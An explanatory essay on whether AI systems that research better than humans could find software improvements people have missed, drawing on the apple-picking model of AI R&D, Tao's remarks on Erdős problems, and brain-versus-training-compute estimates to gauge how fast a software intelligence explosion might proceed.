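# Could AI Researchers Better Than Any Human Find Software Improvements Humans Have Missed, and How Fast Would Progress Then Be?

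## What software improvements are, and three ways AI could outdo human researchers

A software improvement is any change to algorithms, training methods, data or code that makes AI systems better or cheaper on the same chips. AI also advances because companies buy more and faster chips, but much of the progress comes from better software. Until recently, human researchers found nearly all of these improvements, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research. If they become better at it than the best human researchers, they might find improvements that everyone has missed, and progress might then speed up sharply. Forecasters disagree about whether such improvements exist and how fast AI would advance if AI systems began to find them.

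Muon, which appeared in 2024, is a well-documented example of an ordinary improvement made by human researchers. It is an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters (its internal numbers) after each batch of training text. The usual optimizer, AdamW, scales the adjustment of each parameter separately. Muon treats the parameters in a layer as a matrix and evens out the adjustment so that a few dominant directions do not outweigh the rest. It came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that Muon cut the contest's training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers later adopted it for far larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

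### How developers build a language model

A language model starts as a network of parameters with random values. In pre-training, the developer feeds it a vast amount of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The average error of these predictions is called the loss, and a lower loss means a better model. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result and the model can learn from its own successful attempts. Running the finished model, called inference, takes computing power for every token it produces.

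Software improvements can be made at each of these points. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software" to cover the network's structure, the training algorithm, techniques for obtaining good data, and the fine-tuning and prompting that draw useful behaviour out of a model. It also includes scaffolding, the surrounding program that lets a model use a web browser or work as an agent that carries out a task over many steps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds better management of the research itself.

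Some of these changes let a developer do the same thing with less computing power. Others let a model do something new, or do it better. The two kinds overlap, because a developer who needs less computing power for training can use the rest to train a larger and more capable model. But some gains in capability have no obvious equivalent in computing power. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations and giving it a simple interface. Forethought uses this case to show how hard it is to measure software progress.

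### Measuring an improvement

Algorithmic efficiency is the easier quantity to measure. It is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If training a model of a certain quality takes 100 units of computing power and a new method needs only 50, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Muon cut training time by 21% on the same chips, which is an efficiency gain of about 26%, since 31.4 divided by 24.9 is 1.26.

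Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with 300 units of compute and a method that halves the compute needed has an effective compute of 600, so it can train a model that would have taken 600 units before. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply the same multiplication to computing power as a whole. They assume that each year hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year.

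Researchers estimate the efficiency term by picking a test score or a loss and comparing how much computing power older and newer methods need to reach it. OpenAI found that the training compute needed for image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, the research institute Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of roughly 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate of 4.5 months. Doubling every 8 months is close to a threefold gain per year, and doubling every 4.5 months is more than sixfold. Over three years, threefold annual growth compounds to a 27-fold gain and sixfold growth to a 216-fold gain, so the choice of estimate makes a large difference to any forecast.

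Muon's measured efficiency depends on what a test holds fixed. Its developers, Jordan, Jin and colleagues, reported in *Muon* (2024) that it improved sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text, by more than 30%. A later paper with the same short title, *Muon* (2025), found that it reached a given loss with 48–52% of the computation that AdamW required, roughly a doubling of efficiency and far more than the 26% gain in the speedrun. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW did better for small language models when the two were compared by training time. Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports an advantage for Muon when each training step processes a large batch of text, and tests it on a model with 72 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of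 text.

A gain in pre-training can also disappear after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pre-training text, a model trained with AdamW does better after fine-tuning than one trained with Muon. Larger models need less text per parameter for this reversal. These results don't contradict each other, because they measure different resources at different model sizes and stages of training. A single figure for what an improvement is worth leaves out those choices.

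The multiplication behind effective compute works neatly only if an improvement saves the same proportion of computing power in small and large models. Some improvements are scale-dependent. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. When computing power and software advance together, as they have for the past decade, it is hard to tell how much of the progress software would have produced alone.

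Two other yardsticks measure what models can do, whatever the cause. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together on a single scale, much as examiners do when pupils take different exams. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so 150 is not "15% better" than 130. If the index starts to climb more steeply, progress has sped up, though developers can inflate scores by tuning their models to the benchmarks. The index rises with added chips as well as better software, so a steeper climb alone would not show that software was improving faster.

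METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each agent several times on each task, and fits a curve of success against human time. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the agent usually finishes several times faster. It does not mean that the agent can do any two-hour piece of a researcher's job, because the test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but measurements above 16 hours are still unreliable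 with those tasks. When the ECI began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

### More, faster and better researchers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems that did all of this could surpass today's human researchers by being more numerous, working faster or being better at the job.

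AI researchers can easily outnumber human ones, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, without recruiting or teaching any of them. People already direct several agents at once. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the company's heaviest users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day by June 2026. Agents are also plainly faster, since one can write in a single attempt a program that a person would build up over an afternoon. Being better is separate from speed and numbers, and means having sounder research judgement (the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying) or seeing a solution that the best human specialists would not see.

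More researchers or faster researchers would find the same improvements sooner. An improvement that human researchers would reach in twenty years might take two years for a workforce of equal ability and ten times the speed, if nothing else slowed it down. Only better researchers could find an improvement that no human would ever have found, because only they have a longer reach, where reach means the hardest improvement a researcher is able to find. This distinction is less clear in extreme cases. If people would have needed a thousand years to find an improvement, then for practical purposes they would have missed it, but a fast enough workforce of human ability could still find it. It is less certain that greater numbers could make up for lower ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

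In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) drew much the same distinction for machine intelligence in general, between an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, and a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones. He argued that either could happen without the other. He also noted that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had discussed the effects of a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers.

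Of the three advantages, numbers are the simplest to estimate. Chan, Winter and colleagues divide the tokens that one developer could generate in a day by the tokens that a day of research takes. OpenAI has enough chips for inference to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which stand in for one researcher's working day:

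10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers. If the estimate of tokens per researcher-day is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million workers of all kinds, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It converted about 19 trillion tokens a day into workers in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person one hour, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million. A third approach, dividing the available computing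 power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000.

Even the lowest of these figures exceeds the roughly 10,000 people whom Epoch AI counts at the leading laboratories, so the claim that AI researchers could vastly outnumber human ones would hold even if the inputs were far off. But the arithmetic applies only to tasks that AI systems can already do, and a system able to do all of a top researcher's work might cost much more to run than today's models. If it used a hundred times as many tokens per day of work, 20 million researchers would become 200,000. The calculation also assigns every inference chip to research and leaves none for customers. Even 20 million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's work and compete for experiment compute, the computing power needed to test their ideas. The figure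 also doesn't indicate whether any of them could find improvements that people cannot.

### Good's argument and its two questions

The idea that machines might surpass people at this work goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good argued that a machine far better than every human at intellectual work could also design better machines than people could, because design is intellectual work. He expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

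The argument joins two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether better designs exist that people have missed and a more able researcher could discover. Good assumed that they do and did not try to describe them, writing of the later machines, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The second is whether each improvement would make the next one come sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, treats this as a question about growth rates, namely how much new ability a machine gains by applying its existing ability to its own design.

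Even if AI researchers could find software improvements that humans have missed, that would not settle how fast progress would be. A system better than any human might find all the missed improvements within a few months. AI would have made a large jump, but would then advance no faster than before. Progress could also accelerate without any missed improvements to find. Copies of an AI system no better than a good human researcher might reduce the compute needed to run it, so that the same chips could run more copies, and the field would then make ordinary improvements at a growing pace. If software improvements alone compressed years of AI progress into months or less by either route, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

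## Why research ability above the human best might open a stock of untried improvements

People find software improvements by trying whatever they can think of and afford to test. After enough years they will have found much of what lies within their ability, and a more able system would then start on ground that nobody has searched. The argument for a stock of untried improvements has four premises:

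1. Software improvements differ in how hard they are to find.
2. Human researchers have already found a large share of the improvements within their reach.
3. Harder improvements exist, which even the best human researchers cannot find.
4. An AI system with a longer reach could find those harder improvements, and would meet all of them untouched, since nobody could have found any of them earlier.

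If all four premises are true, a small gain in ability matters far more just above the human best than just below it. Researchers have already found most of the improvements that a system slightly weaker than the best of them could find, so it is left with what they overlooked. A slightly stronger system can also find improvements that are too hard for any human, and none of those have been found yet. But the premises could be false. There might be few worthwhile improvements that are too hard for the best researchers to find. Or people may have found only a small part of what they are able to find, in which case weaker AI systems would have plenty to do and passing the human best would change little.

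### Apples at different heights

Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, built a simple model of this kind to measure what AI agents working on their own contribute to AI research. They liken improvements to apples on a tree. A person can pick apples up to a certain height, while a robot picks faster for the same money but reaches only the lower part of the tree.

Set human reach at 1 and call the agents' reach z. In the simplest case the improvements are spread evenly between heights 0 and 1, so agents with a reach of 0.6 can find 60% of them. People find the remaining improvements at a rate r_H for each unit of money spent on them, and x_H is the amount spent. For agents the rate is r_A and the amount is x_A. The share of improvements still unfound is then:

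share remaining = z·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−z)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can reach, and the second covers those that only people can reach. The exponentials represent diminishing returns. When r_H is 1, each unit of human effort leaves exp(−1), or about 37%, of the remaining improvements unfound.

Suppose that z is 0.6, r_H is 1 and r_A is 5, so that agents work five times as fast as people for the same money. After one unit of human effort and no help from agents, the share remaining is 0.368. A company then spends one unit on agents:

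0.6·exp(−6) + 0.4·exp(−1) = 0.149

People working alone would have needed about 0.9 further units of effort to get that far. A second unit of agent effort lowers the share only to 0.147, a reduction that people could achieve with about 0.01 units of effort. The agents are as able as before, but they have run out of improvements easy enough for them to find.

However much a company spends on agents, the formula implies that each generation can add at most the equivalent of −ln(1−z) units of human effort, where z is the share of improvements the agents can reach. This limit is 0.9 units when they can reach 60% of the improvements, 2.3 units at 90% and 4.6 units at 99%. Agents can therefore contribute much more as their reach approaches that of humans.

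With the numbers above, the cheapest plan is to spend the first 0.36 units of any budget on agents and the rest on people. After that point, money spent on people achieves more, because most of the remaining improvements are too hard for the agents to find. Each unit of human effort then removes the same proportion of the remaining improvements as it did before. The agents therefore advance the work once but don't speed up the human work that follows.

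A more able model's agents can find improvements that earlier agents could not, but once they have found them, they stop again. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation below human level to bring a one-time jump. Overall progress may still look smooth, because new models appear often, people use AI as an assistant as well as letting it work alone, and human discoveries give agents new improvements to find.

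An agent's value therefore depends on who has already worked on the software. An agent may improve a program that only people have optimised by as much as a week of human work would, but running the same agent again will not add another week's worth. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. Most models of AI-driven research represent software quality as a single number, so they don't distinguish a program that agents have already searched for improvements from an equally good one that they haven't.

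### Tao's jumping machines

The mathematician Terence Tao described a similar pattern in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Erdős problems are about 1,100 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve some fifty of them within a few months, and then the successes had almost stopped. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem, and none had produced a further solution by AI alone. He compared the problems to walls of unknown height in a dark mountain range, and the AI tools to "jumping machines" that can jump two metres, higher than any person, and had already cleared the lowest walls. He guessed that after the next big advance in the models, "a few more will be breached".

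Later events fit that guess. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture in May, and that on 1 August the company announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three further Erdős problems. The apple-picking model implies this pattern of a pause followed by a new burst with a stronger AI. This is only weak confirmation, because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems they tried or how much computing power they used. Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that most public evidence on AI's mathematical ability suffers from reporting bias, since companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures.

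Patel drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same plateau. He said that once AI reaches a certain level, it can solve every problem at that level, because a company can run a million copies at once. Tao agreed that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth, but he said that in systematic studies an AI tool solved any given problem only 1% or 2% of the time. At that rate, trying each problem once would miss many that the tool could solve, and only repeated attempts would show which problems were beyond it.

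Tao's machines can jump higher than people, so their limit has a different cause from that of the orchard robots. A person can climb a wall too high for any jump by stopping at a handhold and continuing from there. In March, Tao thought AI tools were bad at building on partial progress in this way. By November they were much better at it, at least when working with an expert. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An AI system can therefore solve harder problems by learning to work in stages, as well as by making bigger jumps.

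### What changes at human level

In the second version of their model, Cunningham and Shetty let the improvements feed back into the agents. Time runs in generations of AI models. In each generation the agents find every improvement up to their reach z, and people have found a share p of all those within human reach. Write F(z) for the number of improvements up to difficulty z, and f(z) for their density, meaning how many lie close to that difficulty. The total found so far is:

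found = F(z) + p·[F(1) − F(z)], when z is below 1

found = F(z), when z is above 1

The total then sets the reach of the next generation:

next reach = k·max(0, found − threshold)

The threshold is the number of improvements people must find before they can build a useful agent. The growth constant k is how much reach each further improvement adds.

The effect of passing human level is derived from these model equations, not from observations of real systems. While z is below 1, a small increase in reach gives agents access to f(z) improvements per unit of reach, but people have already found a share p of them, so only (1−p)·f(z) are new. When z is above 1, people have found none, so all f(z) are new. If improvements are equally common on both sides of z = 1, the number of new improvements per unit of extra reach rises by a factor of 1/(1−p) as agents pass human level.

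Suppose that p is 0.9 and that there are 100 improvements in every band of difficulty 0.1 wide. When the agents' reach goes from 0.8 to 0.9, they find 10 new improvements, because people had already found the other 90. When it goes from 1.0 to 1.1, they find 100, which is ten times as many. This increase at human level is greater the more thoroughly people have searched. It would be twofold if they had found half of the improvements within their reach, and a hundredfold if they had found 99%. Nobody has measured p for AI software, so the tenfold figure is only an illustration.

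The number of improvements found rises only gradually as a system passes the human best, since a system slightly above that level can find only slightly more than one slightly below it. But past that level, each further gain in reach leads to more new improvements than before. Whether this produces lasting acceleration depends on how much reach the new improvements add. Cunningham and Shetty give the condition for self-sustaining growth by agents alone as k·f(z) > 1, where f(z) is the number of new improvements that an extra unit of reach leads to, and k is the reach each improvement adds to the next generation. When the product is above 1, each generation gains more reach than the one before.

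This form of the condition applies to agents above human level. Below human level, the same equations give a stricter condition, (1−p)·k·f(z) > 1, because people have already found most of the improvements such agents could find. The table shows three cases with p = 0.9. The middle columns show how much further gain in reach a gain of 1 produces one generation later.

| k·f(z) | Next gain, below human level | Next gain, above human level | Effect of passing human level |
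|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Gains still die out, but more slowly |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | Gains that were dying out begin to grow |
| 12 | 1.2 | 12 | Gains that were already growing grow faster |

In the middle row, a gain in reach of 0.1 below human level leads to a further 0.02 and then 0.004. Above human level, the same gain leads to a further 0.2 and then 0.4. With p at 0.9, passing human level turns fading gains into growing ones whenever k·f(z) lies between 1 and 10. In the top row the yield also rises tenfold, but each gain is still half the one before. An initial gain of 0.1 and those that follow it total 0.2, so AI would make one more jump and then slow down.

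The equations also include a requirement missing from the four premises. The improvements that people can find must be enough to build a researcher better than people. While the agents are below human level, people and agents together can find no more than F(1), the total within human reach, so the next generation can exceed human reach only if k·(F(1) − threshold) is greater than 1. Otherwise, software progress stalls before any of the untouched stock is found. More chips might carry a system past that point, but the model leaves out hardware.

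It also measures time in generations, not months. Ten times as many improvements per generation would make progress ten times as fast only if each generation took no longer to build and each improvement helped as much. Harder improvements could take longer experiments or more computing power to find, and Cunningham and Shetty note that they treat progress as depending on thought alone.

### Uneven skills

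In the orchard analogy, each apple is equally high for people and robots, but real AI systems can be brilliant at one task and poor at another that people find easier. In *Math 2.0* (2026), Tao calls AI performance "extremely jagged" both within mathematics and outside it. Tao (2026) wrote in a post of 8 September that AI had flattened the differences in difficulty across many areas of mathematics, and that no clear boundary separated the problems it could solve from those it could not. He attributed this partly to how fast the technology was changing and partly to companies' refusal to disclose their negative results.

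Controlled tests suggest that how hard a problem is for people is still a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. In the second round of First Proof, a project Tao describes, mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AIs on 68 problems that nobody had solved, chosen for interest and difficulty from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem for each AI, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The comparison between the two tests is loose, because the models differed and the Erdős test required proofs that a computer could check.

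Uneven skills make the change at human level smaller and more gradual. Suppose an AI system is still weaker than people overall, but a fifth of the improvements that come within its reach as it gets better are too hard for any person. If people have found 90% of the rest, then 28% of the improvements are new (all of that fifth, plus a tenth of the other four fifths). When the system later reaches improvements that are all beyond people, the share rises to 100%. That is less than a fourfold increase, compared with a tenfold one in the model with a single line of difficulty. The system would reach some of the untouched stock before it surpassed people overall, so an AI system that finds something people have missed need not be close to surpassing them at research in general.

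Some parts of AI research suit agents better than others. Cunningham and Shetty argue that most of the remaining improvements in pre-training are hard to reach, because it takes a long and expensive experiment to tell whether a change works at scale. Agents should do well at prompting and scaffolding, where trials are quick and cheap. AI systems might pass the best human specialists in one part of AI research years before another, and the yield from research would then change in several smaller steps.

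Mathematical talent may not carry over to AI research either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Djbinder, 2026) calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says nobody knows yet whether that will happen. Yudkowsky's case is strongest for changes that a quick run can confirm, such as faster code, and weaker for improvements that depend on scale, where the decisive test may be a very large training run. Mathematicians also give AI a list of stated problems, whereas no list exists of undiscovered software improvements.

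### Research as a search over a landscape

Tao's mountain range and the apple tree are both simplified pictures of a search problem. Each possible way of building a model can be represented as a point on a map, with its performance as the height of the ground. A researcher knows the height only at points that someone has tested and wants to find higher ground. Small adjustments, such as changing the learning rate, lead to the top of the nearest hill. A new network design or optimizer may mean crossing a valley to a different hill, where the first attempts can perform worse than the old method.

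Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents are good at refining existing approaches but worse at finding very different ones. The agent experiments they cite mostly produced modest adjustments. On this view, finding more distant improvements requires the ability to judge whether a very different approach is worth pursuing before anyone has tested it. That ability is close to research judgement, and agents don't gain it by refining existing approaches faster.

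The apple tree is a special case of the landscape in which each improvement adds its own benefit whatever else a developer has done. Real improvements interact, so one discovery can bring others within reach or make old ones useless. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contributor cut training time by 8% by borrowing an arrangement of connections from a 2015 computer-vision network, and later records kept building on it.

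### Human reach can rise too

Cunningham and Shetty keep human reach fixed at 1, but in practice people learn from whatever AI finds. An idea that no person could have discovered can still be easy enough to use once it is written down. Quanta Magazine reports that after OpenAI's model disproved the Erdős conjecture in May, human mathematicians substantially improved its result within weeks, and related techniques were used to solve other important problems within days.

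Human discoveries can also help machines. In the summer of 2026, after about two years of work, the mathematician Stadlmann improved a twelve-year-old record about prime numbers. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart, and she lowered that figure to 240. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that the company Axiom Math fed her ideas into its automated proof system and reached 212 within three days. Mathematicians thought she could have come close to 212 herself with more time and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then lowered the figure to 186. A human discovery had put new apples within the machines' reach, an effect that Cunningham and Shetty leave out of their equations.

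If people and AI keep extending what each other can do, then to reach the untried stock an AI system has to surpass the best researchers working with AI, whose ability is higher than the unaided human best and keeps rising. By the time an AI system could work without researchers, they would already have found some of the improvements that were beyond unaided humans. The system might still find many new improvements, but fewer than the fixed line at 1 suggests.

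The model also assumes that people search evenly, finding the same share p of improvements at every difficulty up to their limit. They probably find the easy ones first. They might have found 99% of the easiest improvements, half of those at difficulty 0.9 and almost none at the limit of their ability. As an AI system improved, it would then find more and more untried improvements well before it reached human level. The yield would double between 0.9 and 1.0, with no jump at 1.0. The sharp change in the model depends on people having searched thoroughly right up to their limit.

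### How many improvements lie just above human level

The reasoning so far depends on improvements being about as common just above human level as just below it. If they are only a tenth as common above, and people have found 90% of those within reach, the tenfold rise disappears, because there would be as many unfound improvements just below human level as just above it.

Human research gives little direct information about how many improvements lie beyond human ability, because everything people have found was within their reach. A slowdown in human discoveries could mean that people had found nearly all of the many improvements within their reach, and there may well be many harder ones left. It could equally mean that improvements become scarcer as they get harder. Forecasters who look at the same slowdown can therefore reach opposite conclusions about what a better researcher would find.

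Progress depends on the size of the improvements as well as their number, and hard ones are not reliably bigger. Muon's 21% saving in the speedrun came from original research. But Cunningham and Shetty list one record that combined techniques already known elsewhere and gained 32%, and another that imported existing software and gained 30%. A stock of clever improvements worth 1% each would speed progress less than a few large, obvious ones that everybody had neglected.

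Mathematics offers the closest thing to a measurement of this effect. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI used agents based on an unreleased model to work on 4,000 problems, and by 6 October they had solved at least 372 within weeks. The average solution took computing power equivalent to about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. Greater ability had opened up a sizeable stock of results that people had not obtained, and obtaining them took little computing power.

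It is less clear how many of those problems were beyond human reach. A problem can stay open because nobody is able to solve it or because nobody has tried very hard, and only the first kind belongs to the stock that this argument depends on. Tao told Patel that almost all of the first fifty Erdős problems to be solved had practically no literature, and that a typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result, so these were easy problems that people had neglected. The October collection is better evidence of ability beyond the human best because it included many problems that experts had tried and failed to solve for decades, though OpenAI has not released data on the problems its agents failed to solve.

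The example of mathematics also doesn't guarantee that AI software has a similar stock of untried improvements. Tao notes that there is no upper limit to how difficult mathematical problems can be, so there will always be harder ones to solve. But training a model to a fixed standard takes at least some computation, so the savings from better software must run out somewhere above that minimum.

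## How much room for improvement is left

Nobody knows how to calculate the least computation that could produce a system as good at research as a person. Forecasters therefore start with the human brain, which can already do research. They compare the computation a person's brain performs from birth to adulthood with the computation used to train a frontier model. If the brain learns with far less, more efficient ways of learning than today's must exist.

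### The brain's computation and a training run

The unit on both sides is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Tom Davidson, who studies AI forecasting at Forethought, puts the brain at about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years contain about 10^9 seconds, which gives:

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Davidson and Thomas Houlden use this total in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Counting only the years up to age 18 would lower it to about 6 × 10^23. The number of operations per second matters much more. Neurons don't do arithmetic, so researchers have to guess how much arithmetic would do the same work. If that guess is off by a factor of 100, the total could be as low as 10^22 or as high as 10^26.

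Companies seldom publish their training compute. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A reply points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so some could have used more. Mythos may be one of these. *my picture of the present in ai* estimates that it used about 10^27 FLOP, assuming three months on 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their top speed.

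The table shows how many times more computation each training run used than a human upbringing.

| Training compute | Brain total 10^22 | Brain total 10^24 | Brain total 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (upper figure for most 2026 Claude models) | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 10^27 (estimate for Mythos) | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The middle column's estimate of the gap is two to three orders of magnitude, but estimates across the whole table range from zero to five. The comparison also treats a frontier model and a person as equally capable, though the model knows far more facts than any person and still cannot do all of a good researcher's job. If today's methods needed 10^28 FLOP to produce a system that could, the gap in the middle column would be four orders of magnitude.

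A common objection is that evolution did part of the brain's training. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the brain a baby starts with, whereas a model starts from random numbers, so a fair total for the brain would include some of evolution's work. The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. Davidson and Houlden note that it holds at most about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which is far too little to store what an adult knows. It could hold a good design for a learning system, along with some instincts. AI researchers look for such a design themselves, and the compute figure for a training run leaves out their failed experiments too. The comparison is therefore a reasonable measure of how efficiently a well-designed system can learn, but it leaves out the work of finding the design.

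### Words heard and tokens read

The gap in data looks much larger. If we assume a child hears 30,000 words a day, the total by age 18 is about 200 million. At 10,000 or 50,000 words a day, it would be 66 million or 330 million. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 series uses about 450 billion parameters to process each token and trained on 60 tokens for each of those parameters. That comes to 27 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, this is about 100,000 times as much language as the child hears, or between 60,000 and 300,000 times using the other two daily figures.

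A count of words leaves out what people learn from sight, touch and their own actions. Davidson and Houlden count one data point for every second of life up to age 30, or 10^9 in all, which gives the model 27,000 times as much data as a person. A second of vision could equally count as thousands of data points, which would shrink the gap further. The model also learns hundreds of subjects and languages, more than any one person studies.

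The brain learns from less data partly by doing more computation on each data point. Using the figures above, it performs about 10^15 operations per data point, while a model trained on 27 trillion tokens with 10^26 FLOP performs about 4 × 10^12 per token, roughly 270 times fewer. A learning method that matched the brain's data efficiency might therefore save much less computing power than the factor of 100,000 suggests. It would be most valuable for skills on which little data exists, which probably include research judgement.

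### From the brain to the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first do all AI research, software will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limits. This range is the sum of two gaps. The first, between such a system and human learning, is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They get it by comparing an assumed training run of 10^28 FLOP with the brain's 10^24 and allowing for error on both sides. The second, between human learning and the limits, is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. To estimate the second, they interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than it is in the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results.

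| Possible gain over human learning | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

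The low guesses multiply to about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 orders of magnitude was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the top of the range to 10 orders.

The estimate for the largest factor, more data, relies on Chinchilla scaling, a rule that a language model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, so by that rule it would need 2 × 10^15 data points, or about 60 million years of life at one data point per second. A smaller network trained on more data than the brain receives could then match it with about 30,000 times less computation. Taken literally, that means about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of a frontier training run. Today's methods come nowhere near human ability with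 that little computation, so the estimate holds only if the brain's better way of learning follows the same rule. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it may not.

Their orders of magnitude describe how much more a developer could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. At the top of the range, a training run of 10^28 FLOP would produce a system that would take 10^44 FLOP with the starting software. They do not claim that a system that takes 10^28 FLOP with the starting software could be trained with 10^12, which an H100 chip can perform in under a millisecond. Algorithmic efficiency measures savings at a fixed level of ability, and these may therefore run out much sooner. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat the range as 6 to 16 years of progress and use it to forecast how fast AI would advance.

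### Criticism of the estimate

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the figure. The reader also worried that the paper's equations and simulations would make guesses look like measurements. Davidson agreed that this factor was especially ungrounded, because it covered every improvement that nobody had listed separately, and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's range. But he defended the estimate as a whole, saying that readers can check the reasoning behind some of the factors and that the interviews could have turned up no large gains beyond the brain.

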